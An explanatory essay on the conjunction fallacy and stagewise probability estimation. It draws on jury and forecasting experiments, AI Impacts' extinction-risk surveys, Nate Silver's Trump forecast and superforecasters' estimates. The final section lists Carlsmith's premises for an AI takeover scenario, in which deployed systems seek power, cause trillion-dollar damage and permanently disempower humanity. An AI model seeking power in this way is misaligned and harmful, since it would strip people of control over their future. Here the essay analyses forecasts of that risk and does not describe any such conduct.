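With four elements at 70% each, Bill's full story has a probability of 24%. A rival story in which one particular element is false and the other three are true has a probability of 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.30, or about 10%. Bill's version is thus more than twice as likely as any other single version. If Steve has to commit to one version, a reasonable juror may well prefer Bill's. Steve does better if he only has to show that something in Bill's story is probably wrong.

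Irvine summarises a different reply from Schwartz and Sober. They argue that in most states a jury doesn't have to find for the claimant just because each element is proved, since the whole claim must also meet the standard of proof. They add that elements are often connected, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong answer.

Relative plausibility is a reasonable defense of a verdict for Bill, but it explains the probability estimates less well. A juror who preferred the better story could find for Bill while putting his whole case at 24%. Irvine's participants rarely did anything like this. In the third experiment, their verdicts agreed with their own overall probabilities in an average of 11.2 of the 12 cases, so they generally found for Bill because they thought his whole case was probable. That experiment also gave them two percentages rather than rival stories to compare.

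Most of the mock jurors also did not strictly follow the rule that Bill must prove each element. Of the 261 people in the fourth experiment who judged the elements separately, 72% found for Bill at least once after deciding he had failed to prove an element. Real juries may do better because they deliberate, and conversation reduced errors on the Linda problem in Santa Barbara.

### Direct estimates and products

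Irvine's results show that people's overall estimates disagree with their component estimates, but they don't show which are closer to the truth. An earlier experiment with Norwegian law students has the same limitation. According to Irvine, Goldsmith (1978) asked the students how likely it was that a cigarette lighter found in a stolen car belonged to the defendant, that the defendant had left it there, and that both were true. Their direct estimates for the compound event were generally higher than the figures he calculated from their estimates of the two parts. If he simply multiplied the two estimates, the direct estimates may have been more accurate, because a lighter that the defendant left in the car is very likely to be his.

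A task with known probabilities can settle the question. In their second marble experiment, Nilsson and colleagues had 41 students learn the contents of four boxes and estimate the chance of drawing a colored marble from each. For 20 of the students, these estimates stayed on the screen while they judged pairs of draws, while the other 21 had to remember their own.

Students who relied on memory overestimated the pairs by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.08 for those who could see their estimates. Students broke the conjunction rule in 58% of judgments from memory and 41% with the display, a difference that could be due to chance. The display helped students who already tended to multiply, but those who averaged broke the rule more often with it, apparently because they averaged more consistently.

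The students with the display judged the single draws well, with an average error of 0.03 or less, so multiplying those estimates would probably have given more accurate answers for the pairs than the students' direct estimates. With real events, people's estimates for the components may be much less accurate.

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, asked 36 people to forecast real events, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar within two months. The participants judged the probability of combinations of events directly and also gave the separate probabilities needed to calculate it. The researchers then compared both sets of forecasts with what happened.

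The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated (their probabilities matched the actual frequencies no more closely) and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. People forecast combinations about as well as single events, which is surprising if combinations are especially hard to judge. But the study was small, and some of its combinations required only one of the events to happen, so it isn't a pure test of compound events.

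In a later review, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) point out that breaking up a judgment works only if the separate estimates are free of bias, because combining them magnifies any systematic error. They also report that neither the 1988 study nor a later one found that more coherent forecasters were better calibrated. They suggest letting people break up a problem however suits them, and accepting a direct estimate when someone finds that easier.

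A different way of breaking up a question did improve accuracy. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and by way of a related event. For the late train, this method would use snow as the related event. The commuter estimates the chance of snow, then the chance of a late train with snow and without it:

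P(late) = P(snow) × P(late given snow) + P(no snow) × P(late given no snow)

With the figures from the 100 winter mornings, this is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.225 = 0.30. The calculated answers were more accurate than the direct ones and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire.

This calculation produces a weighted average, so an estimate that is too high can offset one that is too low. If both estimates for the late train are a tenth too low, the result is also a tenth too low. In a stagewise product, like the one for the footbridge, such errors compound. The students' success with this method is therefore weak evidence about whether a stagewise product is more accurate than an overall judgment.

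## Nested forecasts by separate groups

The mock jurors judged a whole claim alongside its elements, but many forecasters are asked about only one event. In two real forecasting exercises, one group judged an event and another group judged a nested event, which could happen only if the other event did. Professional forecasters took part in the first exercise, in 1982, and AI researchers took part in the second, in 2022 and 2023.

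### Poland, oil and a flood

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts who worked for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. A second pair of questions was about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, alone or together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

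Three months earlier, 245 students at the University of British Columbia had answered similar questions. Half of them estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America in 1983 in which more than 1,000 people would drown. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood with more than 1,000 deaths. The geometric means of the answers were:

| Forecast for 1983 | Event alone | With the added event | Ratio |
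|---|---|---|---|
| Break in US-Soviet relations (added: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| Fall in US oil consumption (added: rise in oil prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Deadly flood (added: California earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |

The conjunction effect was statistically significant in all three pairs. Working with scenarios evidently didn't prevent it among the professionals, just as medical experience hadn't prevented it among the physicians.

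The geometric mean of *n* answers is the *n*th root of their product. For answers of 0.1% and 10%, it is 1%, while the ordinary average is about 5%. A few very high answers therefore affect the geometric mean much less than the ordinary average. The significance test (a Mann-Whitney test) is also resistant to extreme answers because, like the comparison of random pairs of Munich students, it depends only on which of two answers is higher.

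People chose one of nine probability categories, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more, so different ideas of what "likely" means can't explain the gap. Five of the categories were 2% or lower, which may have encouraged low answers, but both groups used the same scale.

Some forecasters may have read "and" as covering either event, as some people in Berlin did in the Linda problem. The flood question rules out this reading because it describes an earthquake "causing" a flood, and it still produced an effect, though a smaller one.

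As in Munich, the two groups' estimates can't both be right. They are wrong by a combined factor of at least 3.4, but the experiment doesn't show which is further from the truth. The 0.47% may be too high because the invasion made a convincing story, or the 0.14% may be too low because forecasters in that group had to think of reasons for a break themselves. In 1983 the Soviet Union neither invaded Poland nor broke off relations with the United States, but both groups had thought this by far the most likely outcome, so it hardly favors either estimate.

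Tversky and Kahneman accept scenarios as a way to stimulate the imagination and to show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. Scenarios encourage conjunction errors. They also make the success of a plan, which follows from a series of likely steps, seem more probable than an equally probable failure that could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely.

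They also suggest that the oil effect was smaller than the one for Poland because a large fall in oil consumption already makes people think of a rise in prices, so mentioning the rise adds little. In their problems about crimes, a motive tended to raise estimates when it explained the crime well, seemed fairly likely, and wasn't something people would think of unprompted. Researchers could use forecasts of AI catastrophe to test this idea outside the laboratory.

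### Three questions about extinction

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. Its questionnaire had long asked how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* says this wording seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so the 2022 survey included two more explicit questions.

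The broad question was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The control question had "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in place of "future AI advances". The second event is a compound event, because it requires both a loss of control and a catastrophe that results from it. It is narrower than the first because AI could also cause extinction while people controlled it, for instance if a government used it to design a weapon.

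In 2023, AI Impacts repeated both questions and added a version of the broad one that ended with "within the next 100 years". This version is also nested in the broad question, which has no time limit. Neither narrower event contains the other, because loss of control over AI could cause extinction in 150 years, and AI under human control could cause it in the next decade.

AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, and nobody saw more than one. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results for both years. The 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues adds the share of people who answered 10% or more to each question in 2023:

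| Question | Year | People | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | not given |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | not given |
| Broad | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In both years, the median for the control question was twice the median for the broad question. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) acknowledges that the more specific event is "necessarily less probable". It offers noise (different people answered the two questions) and the representativeness heuristic as possible explanations.

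### Round numbers and chance

The medians make the difference look much larger than it is. People usually answer such questions with round numbers like 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%, so a small change in the answers can move the median from one round number to the next. In 2023, just under half (47%) of the people who got the broad question answered 10% or more, so the median was 5%. For the control question the share was just over half (51%), so the median was 10%. A difference of about four percentage points in that share therefore doubled the median. AI Impacts made a similar point about the 2022 result, noting that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

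The means are less sensitive to this problem. In 2022 they differed by 4.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.4 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. The 2023 groups were much larger. With the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report, 23 for the broad question and 26 for the control question, the calculation is:

Difference between the means: 19.4 − 16.2 = 3.2

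Standard error of the difference: √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.19

The difference is about 2.7 standard errors. If the wording had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. The answers are far from normally distributed, but with hundreds of people in each group, that matters much less for comparing means than it did with 30 students in Munich.

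Chance is also a weaker explanation because the result was repeated after it was first noticed. AI Impacts noticed it after the 2022 survey, and surprising patterns found this way often disappear in later data, but this one appeared again in the following year's survey, which had several times as many participants.

The gap also appears among answers well above the divide between 5% and 10%. In both years, the middle half of the answers covered a range of 19 percentage points for the broad question and 29 for the control question. For the control question, the lower end of that range can't be below zero, so the upper end must be at least 29%. For the broad question, the lower end can't be above the median of 5%, so the upper end is at most 24%. High answers were therefore more common when the question mentioned a failure of control, though round numbers may exaggerate this difference too.

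The control group might also, by chance, have contained more people with backgrounds associated with high answers, although the margin of error for a random assignment already allows for such imbalances. Grace and colleagues found that answers varied with background. The median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. It was 10% for people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America.

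The AI surveys thus probably show a small conjunction effect. In 2023 the mean for the narrower event was about 1.2 times the mean for the broader one. That ratio isn't directly comparable with the 3.4 in Istanbul, which uses geometric means. AI Impacts' participants could answer 0%, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. In 2022, a quarter of the participants answered 0% to the older question about extremely bad outcomes.

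Changing the form of the question may shift estimates by far more than these gaps. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, described by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question gave them example odds of rare events. In the *FAQ* on its survey methods, AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its results, arguing that someone who meant 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. All three groups entered their answers in the same way, so the format can't by itself explain the gap between them, but another format might have made it larger or smaller.

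### A cause and a deadline

Both narrower questions add a condition to the broad one, but the two conditions changed the mean answer in opposite directions. Specifying a failure of control raised it by 3.2 points. Specifying a 100-year deadline lowered it by 1.8 points, which could be chance. The deadline also reduced the share of people who answered 10% or more from 47% to 41%, and this drop is probably not due to chance.

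This fits Tversky and Kahneman's account well. A failure of control explains how a catastrophe could happen, as the invasion of Poland explains a break in diplomatic relations, whereas a deadline gives no reason for one and clearly excludes any catastrophe after 100 years. The idea of losing control may also have been new to many participants, since only about 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The others may not have had it in mind when they answered the broad question.

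The main rival explanation is that respondents misread the question. The control question asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" extinction. A hurried reader could assume the inability and give the conditional probability of extinction instead, as some students may have done with the heart attack question in the health survey.

Not many people would have to misread it. Suppose that those who did gave 40% on average, and that everyone else answered like the broad group, with an average of 16.2%. If 13% of the control group misread the question, its mean would be:

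0.13 × 40% + 0.87 × 16.2% ≈ 19.3%

This is almost exactly the survey's 19.4%. The 40% is a guess, but it shows how little misreading it would take to produce the whole effect. The Istanbul question is harder to misread this way because it lists the invasion and the break in relations as separate events that must both happen.

The wording may also have worked as a hint, like the motive in the Mr. P. problem, if people took it to mean that the survey's authors consider loss of control a serious danger. The wording in Istanbul could have had the same effect, although professional forecasters would already have known about the tensions in Poland.

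Even if misreading and hints played no part, the effect wouldn't show that 19.4% is too high. The people who got the broad question may not have thought of a loss of control, which step-by-step questionnaires on AI risk spell out, so their 16.2% may be too low for their own beliefs. They might raise their estimate for the broad event if they also saw the control question, as people did for "bank teller" when they also saw "feminist bank teller".

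In interpreting its own results, AI Impacts reasons that if people put the risk within 100 years at 5%, they presumably put the risk for all time at 5% or more. The same reasoning applied to the control question would give a median of at least 10% for the broad question, but the 1,321 people who answered the broad question had a median of 5%. The inference works only if people's answers to different versions would obey the conjunction rule, and the control question is evidence that they wouldn't always. AI Impacts claims only that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more, which is a safer conclusion because the results for all three versions support it directly.

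### Two answers from the same researchers

No participant answered more than one of the three extinction questions, but almost everyone answered one of them and the older question about AI's overall impact. According to AI Impacts, 97% of the 2023 participants answered the older question, and 95% answered some version of the extinction question, which came near the end of the survey. This is the weak form of joint evaluation, in which the two questions are far apart.

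People answering the older question had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since extinction is an example of the last kind, a person's answer to the extinction question should normally be no higher than their answer for "extremely bad". Assuming that such machines will exist should, if anything, raise the "extremely bad" answer.

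The mean probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, while the mean across the three extinction questions, weighted by the number of people who answered each, was about 16.6%. Since almost all the same people answered both, many of them must have given extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than the wider category that seems to include it. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to these questions as close to each other, which is true of the medians, all 5% or 10%, but not of the means.

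The two events aren't perfectly nested. The extinction questions include permanent disempowerment, which a few people may not consider extremely bad. Others may expect AI to cause a catastrophe without outperforming people at everything. But these views would have to be common, or held by people who gave very high estimates, to explain a gap of more than seven points.

The question format better explains how the inconsistency arose. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes often give each one a share, which leaves less for the worst, whereas people asked separately about extinction can answer 20% without lowering any other estimate. This would explain the gap, but the two answers would still be inconsistent.

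These averages show that asking the same people both questions didn't make their answers coherent. The first question was about AI's overall impact and the second about extinction, with other topics in between, and nothing prompted people to compare the two. The averages don't show what share of people gave conflicting answers, but Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized responses, so anyone can calculate it.

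### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

The most direct test would give the broad question and the control question to the same researchers, in random order. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published such a result. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in its FAQ, published at the end of October 2025.

The broad question reappeared in March 2026, at a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares asked the audience for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40–60% category to 60–80%.

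The event was the same both times, so the figures changed because opinions did, which has nothing to do with the conjunction rule. The figures also can't be used as a broad estimate to compare with AI Impacts' control question. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would continue largely without outside intervention, which makes the answer a conditional probability.

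In a panel survey from May and June 2026, the same people answered several questions about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 70%. Extinction caused by AI by that date would be one such event, so a question about it would be nested in this one.

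Comparing those two answers would be a very easy test to pass, though. Someone who gives 62% to an event with at least 50 deaths is unlikely to give more than that to everyone dying. The Istanbul forecasters and AI Impacts' researchers faced a harder problem, because the added detail gave a reason for the outcome and both events seemed unlikely. A good test for the same people would need a similarly hard pair of questions, placed next to each other for some participants and far apart for others.

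## Trump's nomination in six stages

Most of the errors described so far make compound events seem too probable. Critics of stagewise elicitation think the method makes them seem too improbable, and their standard example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump won the following year.

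Silver's article described six "stages of doom" that Trump would have to survive. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first two states to vote), winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. With a 50% chance at each stage, the product is:

0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 0.016

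Published accounts agree on this arithmetic but differ on whether 50% was Silver's estimate for each stage or an upper limit. According to Arbital, Silver thought Trump had "at best" a 50% chance at each stage, which would make 2% an upper limit too. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, treat 50% as his estimate, as does the statistician Peter Bruce in *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* (Scientific American).

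Silver did not base these numbers on a statistical model. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver later said his team had turned "subjective odds" into percentages because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers too little data. He also used the same figure for all six stages, which suggests that he didn't judge each one separately, so the forecast is a rather poor example of eliciting probabilities stage by stage.

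By early January 2016 Silver had raised his estimate to 12 or 13%. Iowa hadn't voted yet, so at least four stages remained. A 50% chance of passing each of four stages gives only a 6% chance of passing them all, about half his estimate. Yet in December, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he had added a note to the original article saying that the most difficult hurdles were still to come.

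### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Yudkowsky coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which he wrote when Trump had passed four of the six stages. At the time, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination. A 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have given him 25%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable, but he objects to the reasoning that produced it.

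He says three habits make the product of stage-by-stage estimates too low. People don't raise their estimates for later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones succeeded. They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. And they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome.

The gap between 74% and 25% is suggestive, but the two estimates are conditional on slightly different information. The traders knew how Trump had passed the first four stages, including which rivals had dropped out and how many delegates he had. Silver's 25% had to cover every way Trump could have passed them, including narrow escapes that would have left him in a much weaker position.

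### How far a later stage should rise

Suppose a forecaster in 2015 sees a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage with a probability of 90%, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, who passes each with a probability of 40%. If she considers any stage without assuming anything about the others, she gets Silver's figure:

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.50

But every success makes it more likely that Trump is a strong candidate, which raises the probability for the next stage.

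| Stage | Probability given earlier successes | Running product | Running product with 50% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 77% | 15% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 87% | 11% | 1.6% |

Her forecast is 11%, seven times Silver's, although she gives each stage, considered alone, the same probability he does. After four successes she gives Trump a 72% chance of passing the last two. The example shows how much the forecast depends on updating between stages. It doesn't show that 11% was the right forecast, because the inputs are invented and were chosen to give a result near the market's price.

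An experiment with bags of colored balls suggests that people find this kind of updating hard. In *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024), a computer picked one of two bags at random and drew a ball from it. Participants knew what was in each bag and estimated how likely it was that the computer had picked each one. For example, if one bag is three-quarters blue and the other one-quarter blue, a blue ball makes the first bag 75% likely. Some participants saw the ball before they answered, while others had to suppose that it was a particular color.

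Participants who only supposed that the ball was a certain color moved too little from their starting point of 50%, and their answers were over 50% further from the correct ones than those of participants who saw the ball. Aina and colleagues had asked academic economists to predict the results, and most expected that thinking through the possibilities in advance would help or make no difference.

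Traders show a similar weakness. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2021), in *Learning from Unrealized versus Realized Prices*, found that traders who bid before they knew the price neglected what they could infer from each possible price, while those who saw the price first reacted to it roughly as they should in theory.

Neither experiment involved a chain of stages. Updating too little makes the product of the stage probabilities too low when one success makes the next more likely, as it probably did for Trump. But if winning Iowa had exhausted a candidate's money, a forecaster who ignored this would have overestimated the chances of success in the later stages.

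*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, gives a further reason why the updating is hard. It compares the forecaster to an investor who bets against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, and loses each time. On Thursday she should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if her analysis of Boeing has nothing to do with the other three companies. She has learned that other people know something she doesn't, but not what it is. A forecaster who supposes that Trump has passed four stages is in the same position. He has to put more trust in the people who expected this, without being able to reason as they do.

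### Why seeing every stage doesn't help

A reader of Silver's article had all six stages in front of her, as in joint evaluation, so she could see that surviving all six can't be more probable than surviving any one of them. This protected her from the conjunction fallacy, but it only set an upper limit on her answer. If each stage alone has a probability of 50%, the probability of surviving all six could be anything from 0% to 50%. Silver's 2% is consistent with the conjunction rule, as 11% or 40% would be.

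To choose among these answers, she needs to know how strongly the stages are connected, such as how much she can infer about the convention from the result in New Hampshire. She can't learn this from the list or from an inclusion cue.

Aina and colleagues also had one group estimate the probabilities for a blue ball and an orange ball on the same screen, before seeing either. This form of joint presentation removed the harm from hypothetical thinking when one bag had as much blue as the other had orange, but made no difference otherwise. Campaigns are hardly ever symmetrical in this way, and a list of stages to survive doesn't prompt forecasters to consider what a failure would reveal.

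Knowing about the conjunction fallacy may make matters worse. Arbital suggests that people who have read about it are more persuaded by the small probabilities that come from multiplying estimates for each stage.

### Cautious numbers and missing routes

Suppose the right probability for each of six stages, given the earlier ones, is 90%, but a cautious forecaster says 70%:

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.53

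0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.12

Underestimating each of the six stages by 20 percentage points lowers the estimate for the whole event from slightly more than even to about one in eight. The error grows with more stages. In a later LessWrong dialogue, someone splits a claim that is 90% likely into two dozen steps and gives each one 95%, which sounds confident, but the product is only 29%. Each step would need about 99.6% for the product to be 90%.

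Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this, because they have learned that events given a 90% probability often happen less than 90% of the time. To match the market's price in March 2016, a forecaster needed to give Trump about a 90% chance of getting enough delegates and then about an 80% chance of getting through the convention. Few people would have given such high probabilities without the market's support. But caution lowers the product only when the stages are likely. Someone who gives 30% to stages that deserve 10% will get a product that is much too high.

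Missing routes cause a different problem, because even a correctly calculated product then covers only some of the ways the event could happen. In the footbridge plan, the three steps gave 28%. But the council might miss its March deadline, find the money in May and still open the bridge by December. If the council has a 20% chance of missing the deadline, and the bridge then has a 25% chance of opening by December anyway, this route adds 5 percentage points.

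It is less clear how much this affected Silver's forecast. Yudkowsky thought it played no critical role. According to Arbital, it did, because Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight expected in the sixth. But that could equally be a failure to update, since a candidate who arrives at the convention with a majority is almost certain to survive it. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam question whether losing any one stage would have ended a campaign. Trump came second in Iowa, so a forecaster who had required him to win both early states would have ruled him out in February.

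### Is multiplying the mistake?

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so if the product misestimates the probability of the compound event, at least one of the numbers multiplied must be wrong. Yudkowsky knows this, and his first recommendation is to use conditional probabilities. But he also recommends never reasoning in stages, which doesn't follow. One commenter on his post pointed out that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" blurs the difference between breaking an event into stages and doing so badly.

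Yudkowsky's other example was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). He had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that running a revived mind on a computer would be too expensive, because a world that had reached that step would probably have very cheap computers. He also couldn't think of another route to revival that was likely enough to matter.

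He conceded that it is very hard to imagine having watched several surprising things happen. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how this could affect Kaufman's numbers, which implied only about a 3% chance that a body would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later failures less likely.

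Splitting an event into alternatives can inflate its probability in the same way. Suppose an outcome can happen by ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a 2% chance. The total is 20%, but someone who gives each route 5% because they are reluctant to go lower will get 50%. Kaufman's first cryonics model had this problem. It contained so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later cut them back. When every stage must succeed, each stage is also a way to fail, so underestimating the chance of success at each stage is the same error as overestimating the chance of each failure.

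A more recent exchange shows the error running both ways. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and split its argument for an AI catastrophe into five stages. His product was:

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026

He defended the method by saying that he had explicitly assumed the earlier stages each time. He thought Silver's case was different because a Trump who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying "given the earlier stages" doesn't guarantee that someone has updated enough. He also objected to falling back on general uncertainty at each step. Someone who does this for humanity's survival alongside superintelligent AI might think 99% sounds reasonable for any single year, but over a century that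 gives:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The same cautious habit that made Trump's nomination look nearly impossible would here make a catastrophe look more likely than not.

### One forecast and the missing record

Trump's victory doesn't by itself show that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% probability happen about one time in 50. Bruce makes this point, though he still thinks the estimate was far off. Silver also warned against judging a probability by a single event, but Business Insider quotes his conclusion that the early forecasts "were overconfident". The MetaFilter post *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Wang is suspicious of such a revision in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), because a higher number reduces the embarrassment while keeping some credibility. Wang doubts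 that Silver would have published it if Trump had lost.

The nomination is still some evidence that the probability was 11% rather than 1.6%, because it was about seven times as likely at the higher figure. But critics chose this forecast because it had failed, and people don't write essays about low forecasts for candidates who drop out before Iowa.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam make a better objection, which doesn't depend on knowing that Trump won. Seventeen candidates were running, and all of them had to get attention, survive scrutiny and collect delegates. If every candidate had had a 50% chance at each of the six stages, their chances of winning the nomination would have added up to only 27%, although somebody had to win. To give 17 equal candidates a 1-in-17 chance each, the probability per stage must be about 62%. Trump was leading the polls at the time, which undercuts the possible reply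 that he was weaker than the average candidate.

This is good evidence against Silver's inputs, but not against multiplying stage probabilities in general. *Multiple stages of fallacy* claims, with 75% confidence that it is largely correct, that the method gives systematically low answers, but its author had seen no good evidence of this bias in actual forecasts. The bag and trading experiments support one of the mechanisms, but not the conclusion. People's direct judgments often exceed the products of their component estimates, as with Bar-Hillel's bets and Fischhoff's spinners, but in those tasks the direct judgments were the wrong ones.

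The evidence for using stages is also thin. In a Facebook discussion of the dispute, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used stages all the time, but gave no scores. Kaufman points to businesses that estimate what share of potential customers will complete each step towards a purchase. He says that multiplying these estimates works much better than guessing the final figure directly. Such a business can often count how many people went from one step to the next, so it doesn't have to imagine how an early success would change the later odds. Silver had much less data. According to a reader's comment on Wang's post, he later cited six to eight comparable past candidates, all of whom had lost, which is too few to give reliable rates for six separate stages.

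A record of many stagewise forecasts could show whether multiplying the stage probabilities gives estimates that are too low. If a forecaster's products come to 2% for each of 100 unrelated events, about two should happen, and 11 would be strong evidence that the products were too low. Nobody in these exchanges produced such a record.

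## Superforecasters on six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known stagewise forecast of AI catastrophe runs to 2070, so such forecasts won't have a track record soon. Researchers can still ask the same people to forecast each step and the whole event, then compare the answers. Good Judgment, a company that organizes forecasts by superforecasters, collected both kinds of answer in 2022 and 2023.

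The forecasts were about an April 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would involve. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. His argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070:

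1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
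5. Disempowerment: this grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys or drastically reduces humanity's future potential.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so this is stagewise elicitation. Carlsmith's own answers multiply to about 5%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

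He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even in 2021 he was unsure of the 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Three rounds of forecasting

*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a review run by Good Judgment. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them labelled AI experts, each worked alone on the premises. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other and change their answers, and some new participants added forecasts. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith,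 recommended a $231,000 contract for the work.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| The six figures multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
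| Overall figure | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In the superforecasters' columns, every entry except the multiplied one is a median.

By May 2023 the superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiplied to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's figures. For the last three premises, the products were 0.5% and 25%. So they disagreed with him mostly about what would happen after dangerous systems had been deployed. Part of the difference comes from the last premise, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of philosophy or ethics. A forecaster who thinks a future run by AI might be good can give that premise a low probability without disagreeing with Carlsmith about what will happen.

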